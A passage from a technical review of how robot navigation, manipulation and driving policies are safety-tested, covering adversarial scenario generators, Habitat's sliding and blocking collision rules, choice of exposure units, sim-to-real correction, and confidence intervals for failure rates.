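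The success rates aren't comparable, because each set has its own failure rule. The performance rule is lenient because it multiplies the route length by the robot's radius, which allows an average deviation of about 2 metres on a 10-metre route. The safety rule is much stricter. It treats each box as a circle that reaches to the corners, so a robot fails even if it passes the flat side of an 80-centimetre box with 20 centimetres to spare.

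Repeating each variant separates systematic failures from random ones. Nearly all the failures in the safety set came from variants that the robot failed every time. These variants had many obstacles or a box that suddenly appeared. In the other two sets, about two thirds of the failures came from variants that the robot sometimes completed. Pasch and colleagues attribute the random failures in the robustness set to the sensor faults and the length of the tasks.

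Leaving out the variants that always failed lowers the safety set's failure rate from 38.8% to 3.6%. Those variants make up at least a quarter of the set. Some may have failed because the passage was too narrow for the required clearance. Others may have failed because Nav2 reacted badly to a box that appeared a metre ahead, although the robot can brake from full speed within 5 centimetres. Pasch and colleagues tested only Nav2, so their results don't show which failures better software could have avoided.

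The published results also leave out many runs. Twenty runs of every variant would make 109,600, but the reported successes and failures add up to 89,739. Pasch and colleagues exclude startup failures because those don't reflect the navigation software's performance, but don't say whether such failures account for the whole gap. The safety set has the largest gap, with 25,966 outcomes from 37,440 planned runs. If all its missing runs counted as failures, its success rate would be 42.5%.

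### Searching for failures

Systematic variation can produce mostly scenarios that the policy handles well. An adversarial search runs the policy, measures how close it came to failing, and changes the scenario to bring the policy closer to failure. SafeBench, by Xu and colleagues, provides a common starting point for such searches in driving. It uses eight situations that often precede crashes, such as an unprotected left turn or a car running a red light, based on work by the US road safety agency NHTSA. Xu and colleagues laid out ten routes for each situation in the driving simulator CARLA and used four generators to produce 2,352 scenarios.

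The designer of a search first decides which parts of a scenario the search can change. In SafeBench, the Learning-to-Collide generator adjusts only the other road user's starting position, while the AdvSim generator alters the paths of surrounding vehicles. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to drive the other car throughout the rollout, while the tested car's policy stays fixed.

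Ruan and colleagues reward the network for risk, which a second network estimates at every time step on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewarding only collisions would teach the first network little early in training, because collisions are rare in normal traffic. The second network learns from collisions and from the distance between the cars, so the other driver is also rewarded for near misses.

With no other constraint, the other car could learn to cause crashes that nobody could prevent. To limit this, Ruan and colleagues compare the gap between the cars with the distance they need to stop. For two cars heading towards each other at speeds v₁ and v₂, with maximum braking a₁ and a₂, that distance is

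d = v₁² / (2a₁) + v₂² / (2a₂)

The braking limits are 3 m/s² for the tested car and 4 m/s² for the other. If both drive at 10 m/s (36 km/h), they need 16.7 + 12.5 = 29.2 metres to stop. If the gap is smaller, braking alone can't prevent the crash, so the calculation also includes how far the cars could move apart sideways in the time left. The result is a feasibility score, which is negative if neither braking nor steering would help. Whenever the score is below a threshold or about to fall below it, the training stops rewarding risk and rewards the other driver for leaving more room. An ordinary car on a dry road can brake more than twice as hard as 3 m/s², so this limit probably excludes some crashes that a real driver could avoid.

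The threshold also helps produce variety. Ruan and colleagues cycle through eight thresholds, so the tested car sometimes has only a narrow escape and sometimes a wider one. In a sample of their training runs, 37.6% of rollouts ended in a collision at the lowest thresholds, 7.0% near the top of the range, and none at the highest threshold.

After 3,000 training episodes on each route, they keep the ten most dangerous rollouts, which gives 100 for each of the eight situations. Choosing by danger alone could yield ten nearly identical rollouts, so they also measure how many combinations of risk and feasibility the crash scenarios cover. For red-light running, the scenarios covered 20.9% of the possible combinations when the search used both the risk and feasibility limits, and less than 10% when it used only one of them.

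### Plausibility and avoidability in SaFeR

Even when the tested car could physically avoid a crash, the scenario may depend on the other car making a manoeuvre that no human driver would make. SaFeR, a method by Cui and colleagues, therefore limits the other car to likely moves. A model trained on recorded traffic to predict a vehicle's next move assigns a probability to each of 3,969 options, which combine 63 levels of acceleration with 63 rates of turning. From the 20 most likely moves, SaFeR picks the one that brings the other car closest to the tested car while still leaving the tested car a way to escape.

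To judge whether an escape exists, SaFeR estimates the value

V(s) = min over driving policies of the max over time of h(sₜ)

Here s is the current state of the two cars, and h is −1 while they are more than 0.3 metres apart and 16 when they are closer. V is negative if at least one way of driving keeps them apart for the whole period. Cui and colleagues call the set of states where V is negative the Largest Feasible Region. They can't try every way of driving, so they train a network to estimate V from 300,000 simulated interactions. SaFeR heavily penalises any move that takes the tested car out of this region. If all 20 likely moves would take it out, SaFeR picks the least bad one, so an unavoidable crash remains possible.

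Cui and colleagues check danger and avoidability separately. They first let the tested car follow its recorded path without reacting, and 76.1% of SaFeR's scenarios based on Waymo's driving data ended in a collision. They then gave control to a planner, a program that chooses the car's path, and it solved 86.5% of the scenarios. Without the feasibility limit, the collision rate rose to 82.7%, but the planner solved only 52.7%. Loosening the limit on likely moves from ten to 100 raised the collision rate from 20.3% to 80.5%, but made the other car's speeds much less like those of real traffic.

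The planner's success shows that a scenario is solvable, but another planner might solve a scenario that this one fails. The check also isn't fully independent, because Cui and colleagues used the same planner to generate a third of the interactions from which the network learned what is avoidable.

### What unavoidable scenarios do to a failure rate

Suppose that a share u of the scenarios is unavoidable and that the policy fails in a share q of the rest. The measured failure rate is then

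p = u + (1 − u)q

If a policy fails in 10% of the avoidable scenarios (q) and 20% of the set is unavoidable, its overall failure rate p is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. A fix that lowers q to 4% lowers p to 23.2%. The policy now makes 60% fewer avoidable errors, but the reported relative reduction is only 17%. A similar understatement could occur in SaFeR, where the planner failed in 13.5% of scenarios with the feasibility limit and in 47.3% without it.

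Whether to remove unavoidable scenarios depends on the purpose of the test. Removing them makes differences in skill between policies easier to see. But some real crashes are unavoidable for the car that gets hit, so an estimate of how often a car will crash in use has to include them at their natural frequency. They can also be useful in a test that scores severity, because a policy that brakes early hits the other car at a lower speed.

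### Starting from a crash

A recorded crash is plausible because it happened. To turn it into a scenario, engineers work out the vehicles' paths and speeds, rebuild the scene in a simulator, and replace one of the drivers with the policy being tested, as Waymo has done with crashes involving human drivers. But once the policy acts differently from that driver, the engineers have to assume how everyone else would have responded. A set of human crashes also leaves out situations that people handle easily but a policy might not.

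Detailed records of crashes are scarce, so some researchers construct crashes from ordinary drives. In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025) started from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. They chose a moment between 4.5 and 9 seconds ahead and a position in which a nearby vehicle would be touching the recorded car. The angle between the two depends on the type of crash, and is about 0° for a rear-end collision and 90° for a collision at a junction. They calculated a smooth path that would take the nearby vehicle there on time, and discarded the result if the vehicle left the road or hit something else on the way. Their dataset, COLLIDE, contains 8,586 collisions of five types.

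Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, insert a new car at the moment of impact and generate its movement backwards in time. They use a model trained on ordinary traffic to find plausible positions for the car, and set the crash at the moment when the speeds of nearby traffic are hardest to predict. They generate many possible paths, group similar ones, and keep one representative of each group. Starting from the impact ensures that the scenario is dangerous if the tested car follows its recorded path, but a driver who reacted might still have been unable to avoid the crash.

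### What a generator's collision rate measures

Papers on scenario generators usually present a high collision rate as a success. Xu and colleagues define the rate as the average number of collisions per test scenario, so it depends on both the generator and the policy driving the tested car. Ruan and colleagues generated 100 unprotected left turns by searching against CARLA's built-in Autopilot, then replayed them with six other driving programs. They did the same with KING, an earlier generator.

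| Driving program | Collision rate, KING | Collision rate, ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Autopilot | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser | 4% | 16% |
| TD3 | 20% | 57% |
| BehaviorAgent | 77% | 77% |
| SAC | 60% | 79% |
| PPO | 96% | 88% |

With ScenePilot's scenarios, the collision rate ranges from 11% to 88%. ScenePilot causes more collisions than KING on average, but KING causes more for PPO, so neither generator is harder for every policy. SAC, PPO and TD3 are simple policies that receive only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, its rate of turning, and whether there is a vehicle in front. They get no direct information about a car approaching from the side, which partly explains their high collision rates.

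Collision rates also depend on the policy that the generator trains against. When Ruan and colleagues searched against SAC, the three simple policies crashed in 89% of the left-turn scenarios on average, compared with 75% when the search was against Autopilot. The rates also vary with the choice of generator. Across all eight SafeBench situations, the same three policies had an average collision rate of 58.4% with Learning-to-Collide and 89.3% with ScenePilot.

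Some papers use "collision rate" for something other than the failure rate of a driving policy. SaFeR's rate of 76.1% comes from a car that replays a recording instead of running a policy. Chen and colleagues trained a generator on COLLIDE and report a rate of 81%, which is the share of attempts in which the generator produced a collision.

Ruan and colleagues retrained the tested policy, SAC, on ScenePilot's scenarios, and its collision rate on generated scenarios from other routes fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. They report the best of several saved versions of the policy, chosen mainly for its low collision rate, so the 7.2% figure is probably somewhat optimistic. These results don't measure how much the policy improved in ordinary traffic.

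The 89.3% figure can't be converted into a crash rate for normal driving without knowing how often each generated scenario occurs in real traffic, which a search for the worst cases doesn't measure. The figure comes from the ten most dangerous of 3,000 rollouts on each route, and the dangerous situations that drivers meet on the road are not selected that way. So even if a dangerous situation arises every 30,000 miles, it would not be valid to conclude that the policy crashes about once every 34,000 miles.

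## Simulator rules and units of exposure

After fixing the policy and the scenarios, evaluators still have to decide what the simulator does when the robot hits something, which contacts count as collisions, and whether to divide the number of collisions by rollouts, steps, miles or dangerous moments.

### Sliding and blocking

In vision-and-language navigation, a robot receives an instruction such as "walk past the sofa and wait in the bedroom doorway" and follows it using camera images. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) built VLN-SAFE, a benchmark that measures how often the robot hits something on the way. They ran six existing policies, without retraining them, on all 1,839 test episodes of R2R-CE, a standard set of routes through scanned buildings. A rollout succeeds if the robot stops within 3 metres of the goal, and fails if it stops elsewhere or uses up its 500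 steps.

The simulator, Habitat, uses a navigation mesh, which is a map of the floor positions that the robot's body can occupy, and doesn't calculate forces on the robot. When a forward step would end outside the mesh, Habitat moves the robot along the edge of the obstacle under the sliding rule, or leaves it roughly where it was under the blocking rule. Pham and colleagues ran every policy under both rules, with the same episodes and random seed.

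| Policy | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Successes with a collision, sliding | Successes with a collision, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 17.6% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 20.9% |

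When the simulator let robots slide along obstacles, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful rollouts included a collision, depending on the policy. OmniNav had the highest success rate and also the highest share of successful rollouts with a collision. When sliding was blocked, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and OmniNav dropped from first place to third, 19 points behind ETP-R1.

For five of the six policies, the share of successes that included a collision was lower under blocking than under sliding. The share fell because blocking turned many of these successes into failures, which the share excludes, not because the robots moved more carefully. Depending on the policy, 44% to 91% of the successes that included a collision under sliding became failures under blocking, compared with 11% to 42% of the collision-free ones.

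He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for three policies in *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*. Success rates fell by 13.8 to 33.2 percentage points. StreamVLN's fell from 57.1% to 30.3%, close to the drop that Pham and colleagues measured. Yet of the papers Pham and colleagues surveyed that report standard results on this task, only three state which rule they used.

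### Which contacts the evaluator counts

VLN-SAFE counts a collision whenever Habitat flags that it shortened a forward step to keep the robot on the mesh. Some navigation software can't read this flag, so it infers a collision when the robot fails to move. Pham and colleagues reproduced that test, counting a collision when the robot moved less than 0.1 millimetres. If a robot tries to move 25 centimetres, meets a wall at an angle and slides 15 centimetres along it, Habitat flags a collision but the movement test misses it.

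With sliding enabled, the movement test missed every collision in 77.7% to 87.6% of the rollouts that contained at least one. For ETP-R1, it detected collisions in 6.4% of successes, while the flag detected them in 41.7%. If an evaluator used the flag for the baseline and the movement test for the mitigated policy, a mitigation that had no effect would appear to cut unsafe successes by 85%.

The flag has limits too. It records no force or speed, and it can't register people or objects that are missing from the mesh.

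Definitions of a stuck robot vary as well. In VLN-SAFE, a robot counts as stuck after five forward commands in a row that each move it less than 0.1 millimetres. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025), which adds body physics to the same kind of task, requires 50 steps with less than 0.2 metres of movement and less than 15° of turning. It also counts falls, which can't occur in Habitat's simplified version of the task.

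### One guard, two results

Pham and colleagues also tested a runtime filter, which they call a collision guard. It blocks a forward step if depth images show that the step would leave less than 5 centimetres of clearance, or if the robot has already tried the same step from the same spot and barely moved. The guard then turns the robot towards the nearest clear heading, moves it one step, and returns control to the policy.

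Under blocking, the guard removed 62% to 98% of collision steps (steps on which the flag was set) and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points across five policies. Under sliding, the guard changed success by less than one point in either direction across four policies, but raised the share of rollouts that reached the goal without a collision by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

The difference comes from robots that get stuck. Under blocking, when a robot runs into a table, the policy receives almost the same image as before and often issues the same command again. When ETP-R1 repeated a forward step from a spot where that step had already failed, it failed again in all 28,428 cases. CMA used up its 500 steps in 62.8% of rollouts without the guard and in 11.1% with it. For four of the five policies, at least 93% of the net gain in success came from rollouts that had got stuck without the guard.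 For the fifth, StreamVLN, the share was 79%. Under sliding, Habitat already moves the robot past the table, so the guard has few stuck robots to free.

Pham and colleagues confirmed this by running ETP-R1 under blocking with each half of the guard alone. The memory of failed steps, which frees stuck robots, raised success from 50.5% to 57.6%, as high as with the full guard, but the share of collision-free successes stayed at 29.1%. The depth check, which prevents first contacts, raised that share to 39.2%, the same as with the full guard, but total success reached only 52.9%.

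StreamVLN shows how much the choice of rule and measure affects the apparent benefit. The last row follows from the published success rates.

| Measure | Blocking, without → with guard | Sliding, without → with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 27.7% → 50.1% | 56.0% → 56.7% |
| Collision steps per rollout | 201.5 → 6.8 | 26.0 → 9.4 |
| Collision events per rollout | 46.8 → 6.3 | 6.0 → 5.3 |
| Share of successes with a collision | 18% → 41% | 39% → 25% |

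A collision event is an unbroken run of collision steps. Under blocking, the guard cuts collision steps by 97%, yet the share of successes that include a collision more than doubles, because many robots that used to get stuck now reach the goal after one or two collisions. Under sliding, the guard cuts that share by about a third but reduces collision events by only 12%.

Collision steps and collision events can move in opposite directions. With CMA under blocking, the guard cut collision steps by 98%, from 299.8 to 6.3 per rollout, but collision events rose by 59%, from 3.6 to 5.8, because one long push against a wall had become several short bumps. Steps are the better measure for a robot that could burn out a motor by pushing, while events matter more if each new contact might chip a vase.

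### Which rule is closer to a real robot

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) compared Habitat with a physical robot. They scanned a room, rebuilt it in the simulator, and ran nine navigation policies on the same routes in both, with 810 runs in total. With sliding on, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Some policies had learned to take shortcuts by pushing into walls and sliding along them, but the physical robot stopped when its bump sensors touched something.

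Turning off sliding raised the correlation to 0.844. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Kadian and colleagues chose the setting from 22 combinations by how well it fitted the same nine policies in the same room. Still, the mechanism is clear enough that blocking is the better default for robots that stop on contact.

Habitat still lets agents slide along obstacles by default. According to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), all but one of the public Habitat navigation codebases it examined turn sliding off. Instruction-following benchmarks have kept it on, so collision rates from the two fields may not be comparable.

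Blocking isn't fully realistic either because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out slipping and recoverable contact. A real robot may scrape past a door frame that would stop it in the simulator. Developers also built many of these policies with sliding enabled, so part of the drop in success may reflect an unfamiliar rule. Until someone measures how a particular robot behaves on contact, an evaluator can report results with both sliding and blocking.

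### What to divide by

Suppose two policies each control a delivery robot for 100 rollouts, and every collision happens in a doorway. Policy B drives at half the speed of policy A and often gives up before it reaches a door.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 20 | 12 |
| Hours driven | 2 | 2 |
| Distance | 2 km | 1 km |
| Doorways entered | 200 | 60 |
| Collisions per rollout | 0.20 | 0.12 |
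| Collisions per hour | 10 | 6 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 10 | 12 |
| Collisions per doorway | 0.10 | 0.20 |

B looks safer per rollout and per hour, while A looks safer per kilometre and per doorway. If A completes 80 deliveries and B completes 30, A also causes fewer collisions per delivery (0.25 compared with 0.40), so an owner who needs a fixed number of deliveries should prefer A. Someone who spends an hour sitting in a corridor where a robot is working has reason to prefer B.

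The same issue affects mitigations. If a filter halves a robot's speed and collisions per kilometre stay the same, collisions per hour fall by 50%. In driving, a rate per mile avoids this problem but treats a motorway mile and a mile past a school as equal exposure.

A rate per step depends on how the evaluator averages it across rollouts. If one rollout has 50 steps with no collisions and another has 500 steps with 400 collision steps, the average of their rates, 0% and 80%, is 40%. Pooling the steps gives 400 out of 550, or 73%, because it weights each rollout by its length.

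He and colleagues report both the average rate per rollout and the rate over pooled steps, and under blocking the two measures rank DualVLN and NaVid differently. DualVLN has a lower average rate per rollout (13.2%, compared with 18.2% for NaVid) but a higher pooled rate (34.0%, compared with 15.8%). This is probably because DualVLN usually has few collisions but sometimes spends a long time pushing against an obstacle. The choice of measure also affects the size of a reported reduction. After He and colleagues retrained DualVLN to avoid blocked movements and added a network that picks the safest of several candidate paths, the average rate per rollout fell by 54% and the pooled rate by 63%.

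### Risk per opportunity

A robot arm that never picks up a glass can't drop it, so *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of violations by the number of situations in which a rule applied, called triggered events. For example, grasping an object triggers the rule that the grip must stay stable until release. If an arm grasps 200 objects and loses its grip on 10, its risk per trigger is 0.05, however many rollouts that took.

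The tests covered seven policies on the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa365 and the tabletop tasks of LIBERO, with 50 rollouts per task. Failed rollouts had about 1.7 to 7 times the risk per trigger of successful ones, depending on the policy. Failing robots therefore handle each opportunity for harm worse, in addition to encountering more of them. Successful rollouts still had a risk of 0.007 to 0.041 per trigger.

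Because of this gap, a fix can lower the average risk just by making the robot succeed more often. Suppose the risk per trigger is 0.02 in successful rollouts and 0.08 in failed ones, and every rollout has the same number of triggers. If the success rate rises from 50% to 80%, the average risk falls from 0.05 to 0.032, a 36% reduction, although neither kind of rollout has become safer. Reporting the risk separately for successful and failed rollouts would reveal this.

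The denominator also changes how much riskier long tasks appear. On RoboCasa365, the share of rollouts with at least one violation rose from 12% on the shortest tasks to 60% on the longest, a factor of five. Risk per trigger rose from about 0.03 to 0.075, a factor of 2.5. Some of the increase per rollout occurs because longer tasks offer more chances to fail. The ranking of policies was the same per rollout and per trigger on both benchmarks.

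The choice of exposure unit had a large effect on the apparent benefit of training. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of the VLA GR00T N1.5, trained on different data. From the least to the most capable version, the success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%. Violations and triggers both fell by 26%, so the risk per trigger stayed at about 0.05. Huang and colleagues conclude that the robot had less exposure but was no more reliable.

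That conclusion depends on what counts as an opportunity. For the collision rule, the trigger is an unintended contact, and training on the test tasks roughly halved the number of these triggers. A robot that bumps into things half as often is safer in an ordinary sense, but a rate per bump doesn't reflect that improvement. A better denominator for collisions would be a count the policy can't lower by moving carefully, such as the number of times the task takes the arm past an obstacle.

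Opportunities for violations also matter when a prompt makes a robot more cautious. Huang and colleagues told a version of GR00T to put safety before success. A short prompt lowered the violation rate from 71.8% to 69.4% and the success rate from 43.9% to 26.4%. A long list of safety rules lowered them to 65.1% and 6.9%. They don't report the risk per trigger for this test, so violations may have fallen because the robot did less. They call the test exploratory, and its baseline success rate differs from the 54.7% they report elsewhere for the same version.

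### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A reduction measured in simulation may not carry over to physical robots. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) found a large gap between simulated and real performance, with collisions among the main causes of failure on real robots. Pham and colleagues have not tried their guard on a physical robot. A four-legged robot running the policy retrained by He and colleagues reached the goal without touching anything in 41 of 60 trials, compared with 33 of 60 with DualVLN. The retrained policy also did better in simulation, but chance could easily produce a difference of eight trials.

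Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few hardware trials with many simulated ones. They run some scenarios in both settings and use the differences to correct the simulator:

corrected estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired trials

In one experiment, a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate was tested on the same task with about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each attempt was scored from 0 for no grasp to 1 for completing the task. Across 60 paired objects, the average score was 0.25 on hardware and 0.19 in simulation, a difference of 0.06. Adding this difference to the average of 0.17 for 700 further simulated objects gives a corrected estimate of about 0.23.

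Paired results had a correlation of about 0.7, and the method reduced the number of hardware trials needed for an equally narrow confidence interval by more than 25%. For a version of π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. These figures leave out the work of building a 3D model of each object and matching the cameras and lighting. The statistical guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects resemble the real ones, and Badithela and colleagues had to take the simulated objects from a different collection.

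The method saved no hardware trials when π0 was tested only from easy starting positions. Its average score on hardware was 0.983, and the correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05. The correction helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. Here the variance of the differences was 0.029, about twice that of the real results (0.014). More simulations would not have helped, because they don't reduce the uncertainty in the correction.

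This problem is worse when failures are rare. Suppose an arm breaks a glass once in 1,000 attempts on hardware and five times in 1,000 in simulation. In 60 paired trials, there is a 94% chance that no real glass breaks. If no simulated glass breaks in those trials either, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.5%, five times the true rate. If one real glass breaks and no simulated glass does, the correction adds 1.7 percentage points and the estimate rises to about 2.2%, 22 times the true rate. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but an evaluator usually has only one set of trials.

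Pairs of real and simulated runs can be more informative when the measure varies in every run. *Sim2Val* (2025) applies a related correction to automated driving, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For the closest distance to another object at intersections, 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulations gave as narrow an interval as 807 real drives. The correlation between real and simulated distances was above 0.9, which is much harder to achieve for rare crashes. Badithela and colleagues warn that when there are few pairs, intervals from this type of correction can miss the true value more often than stated. An evaluator who wanted to use the result as evidence about crashes would also have to show that crash rates are higher when the closest distance is smaller.

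## Trial counts and confidence intervals

Evaluators often estimate failure rates from very few trials, especially on hardware. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 89 that tested a physical robot, 19 did not give the number of trials. Among the 39 that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common count was ten. A policy that succeeds in all ten trials may still fail in more than a quarter of its runs.

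### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot arm carries a bowl past a glass n times and never touches it. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. 95% confidence means that a limit calculated this way falls below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time.

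| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

An arm that avoids the obstacle in all 50 rollouts of a SafeLIBERO task could still hit it in about one rollout in 17. An evaluator would need about 330,000 episodes without a fall to show that the humanoid in Uesato and colleagues' simulations falls less than once in 110,000 episodes. A humanoid that falls at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing them all without a fall. Importance sampling, which oversamples dangerous scenarios and then corrects the average, can reduce the number of trials.

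### Eighteen runs with a shield

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, tested a runtime filter, which they call a shield, on a small wheeled robot with an arm. A large model interprets the instruction, and a small network chooses each movement using distances from a laser scanner. A formal verification program identifies the inputs for which the small network is safe. For all other inputs, the shield replaces any unsafe movement.

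The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield. Without the shield, it collided in 27.8% of episodes. It reached its goal in 61.1% of episodes either way.

With no collisions in 18 episodes, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/18) = 15.3%. The trials alone therefore can't rule out a rate of one collision in seven episodes. The verification is separate evidence that the shield works, but it depends on the scanner giving correct distances.

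Corsi and colleagues don't say how many episodes they ran without the shield. The smallest number that fits both percentages is 18, with 5 collisions and 11 successes, and the next smallest is 36. The following comparison of the two groups assumes 18 and uses Fisher's exact test. If the shield made no difference, the five collisions would fall at random among the 36 episodes in the two groups combined, and the chance that all five would be in the group without the shield is 1 in 44, or 2.3%. Including the equally extreme result, with all five in the group with the shield, gives a p-value of 4.5%, just below the conventional 5% threshold.

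A single episode could change that conclusion. The p-value would be 10% if the group without the shield had four collisions instead of five, or 18% if the shielded group had one. The shield probably helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. A 95% interval for the absolute reduction runs from about 4 to 51 percentage points.

The equal success rates are also weak evidence that the shield does not reduce task success. With 18 episodes per group, the margin of error on the difference in success is about 32 percentage points. In one of Corsi and colleagues' simulated tests, the shield lowered success from 80.1% to 68.2%, and the hardware experiment was too small to detect a drop of that size.

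### Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals

When some trials fail, the evaluator can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which extends the reasoning behind the zero-failure limit. The upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as few failures as were observed, or fewer. The lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more. For 5 collisions in 18 episodes, the interval is 9.7% to 53.5%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are often wider than necessary.

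The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation and includes every failure rate for which the observed share would lie within 1.96 standard errors of that rate. For 5 failures in 18 trials, it runs from 12.5% to 50.9%. Wilson intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but can contain it less often for particular rates. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for ten trials of 0% to 28% with no successes and 2% to 40% with one.

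Clopper-Pearson is the better choice for certifying that a failure rate is below a limit, because it guarantees the stated confidence. Wilson is suitable for reporting an estimated rate or drawing error bars. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark from outside robotics, uses Wilson intervals for its error bars and one-sided Clopper-Pearson limits for a pass-or-fail check.

The textbook "plus or minus" interval, called the Wald interval, is unsuitable for rare failures. It estimates the standard error from the observed failure rate, so a test with no failures gets an interval of zero width, as if the policy could never fail.

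### How many trials to plan

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for policies whose code the buyer can't inspect. A rollout fails if the robot doesn't complete the task or exceeds a safety budget. To pass, a policy must have a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its failure rate of 5% or less, with 90% confidence. The number of rollouts required rises with the number of failures.

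| Failures observed | Rollouts needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

At 95% confidence, the zero-failure plan would need 59 rollouts instead of 45.

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest rollouts, but it can reject good policies. Suppose a policy with a true failure rate of 5% should have at most a 10% chance of passing. The evaluator can meet this requirement with 45 rollouts and no failures allowed, or with 184 rollouts and up to five failures allowed. A policy that fails 2% of the time has a 40% chance of passing the first test and an 83% chance of passing the second.

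An evaluator who wants to estimate a rate rather than certify a limit can first choose the width of the interval. Abuelsamen calculates that a Wilson interval of plus or minus 20 percentage points needs 21 trials in the worst case, when the true rate is 50%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 10 points raises this to 93 trials, and plus or minus 5 points raises it to 381.

Testing a policy under several conditions requires higher confidence in each interval, because each has its own chance of being wrong. GS and colleagues tested policies under nine combinations of sensor and movement noise and wanted 90% confidence in all nine limits together. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 10% chance of error by nine and so requires 98.9% confidence for each limit. The correction changed the result for one policy for a simulated car, which failed in 4.60% of 10,000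 rollouts without added noise. Its corrected upper limit was 5.10%, so it didn't pass. It would have passed with an uncorrected limit, which would have been about 4.9%.

### Running both policies on the same scenarios

A comparison is fairer if both policies face the same scenarios, because otherwise one may do better just by getting easier ones. In simulation, the evaluator can reuse the random seed that generates each scene. On hardware, the evaluator can overlay a camera image of the first set-up on the live view to help put objects back in the same places.

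McNemar's test uses only the scenarios in which one policy fails and the other doesn't. Suppose a robot arm runs through 50 scenarios, once with a filter and once without. It breaks a glass both times in 5 scenarios, only without the filter in 10, only with the filter in 2, and neither time in 33. If the filter made no difference, each of the 12 scenarios with differing outcomes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would have a probability of 3.9%. In total, the arm breaks the glass in 15 of 50 runs without the filter and 7 of 50 with it. A Fisher test on these totals, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of 9%.

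The number of pairs needed depends on how often the policies' outcomes differ. Abuelsamen gives the following numbers for detecting a 20-point difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level.

| Share of scenarios with different outcomes | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 37 |
| 30% | 57 |
| 40% | 77 |
| 50% | 96 |

Without pairing, each of the two policies would need 93 trials, for a total of 186. Pairing reduces the total to 114 if the policies' outcomes differ in 30% of pairs, but does not reduce it if they differ in 50%.

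*NeutronGym* also reports the number of disagreements, so that readers can see how few episodes a result rests on. This number is the main constraint when failures are rare. Even if a mitigation prevents every failure and causes none, the exact test needs six baseline failures to reach a two-sided p-value below 5%. If the baseline fails once in 1,000 rollouts, that takes about 6,000 pairs. Corsi and colleagues don't mention matching the starting positions in their two groups. If they had matched 18 pairs, the five collisions would give a p-value of 6.3%, which is above the 5% threshold, while Fisher's test gives 4.5%.

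Paired trials can also test whether a change makes a policy worse. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) accepts a reduction in communication between robots only if the data rule out a drop of more than 5 percentage points in success rate. Even if outcomes with and without the reduction matched in all 3,000 scenarios, the data could not rule out a drop of up to 0.23 percentage points, after adjusting for the 25 candidates tested. An evaluator could set a similar limit on how much a shield may lower the success rate.

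### Trials that are not independent

All of these formulas assume that trials are independent. Suppose an arm handles 20 objects five times each and never fails. If the 100 trials are independent, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.0%. If the object alone determines the outcome, there are only 20 independent results and the limit is 13.9%. Most cases lie in between. With a correlation of 0.25 between trials on the same object, the 100 trials carry about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the limit is about 5.8%.

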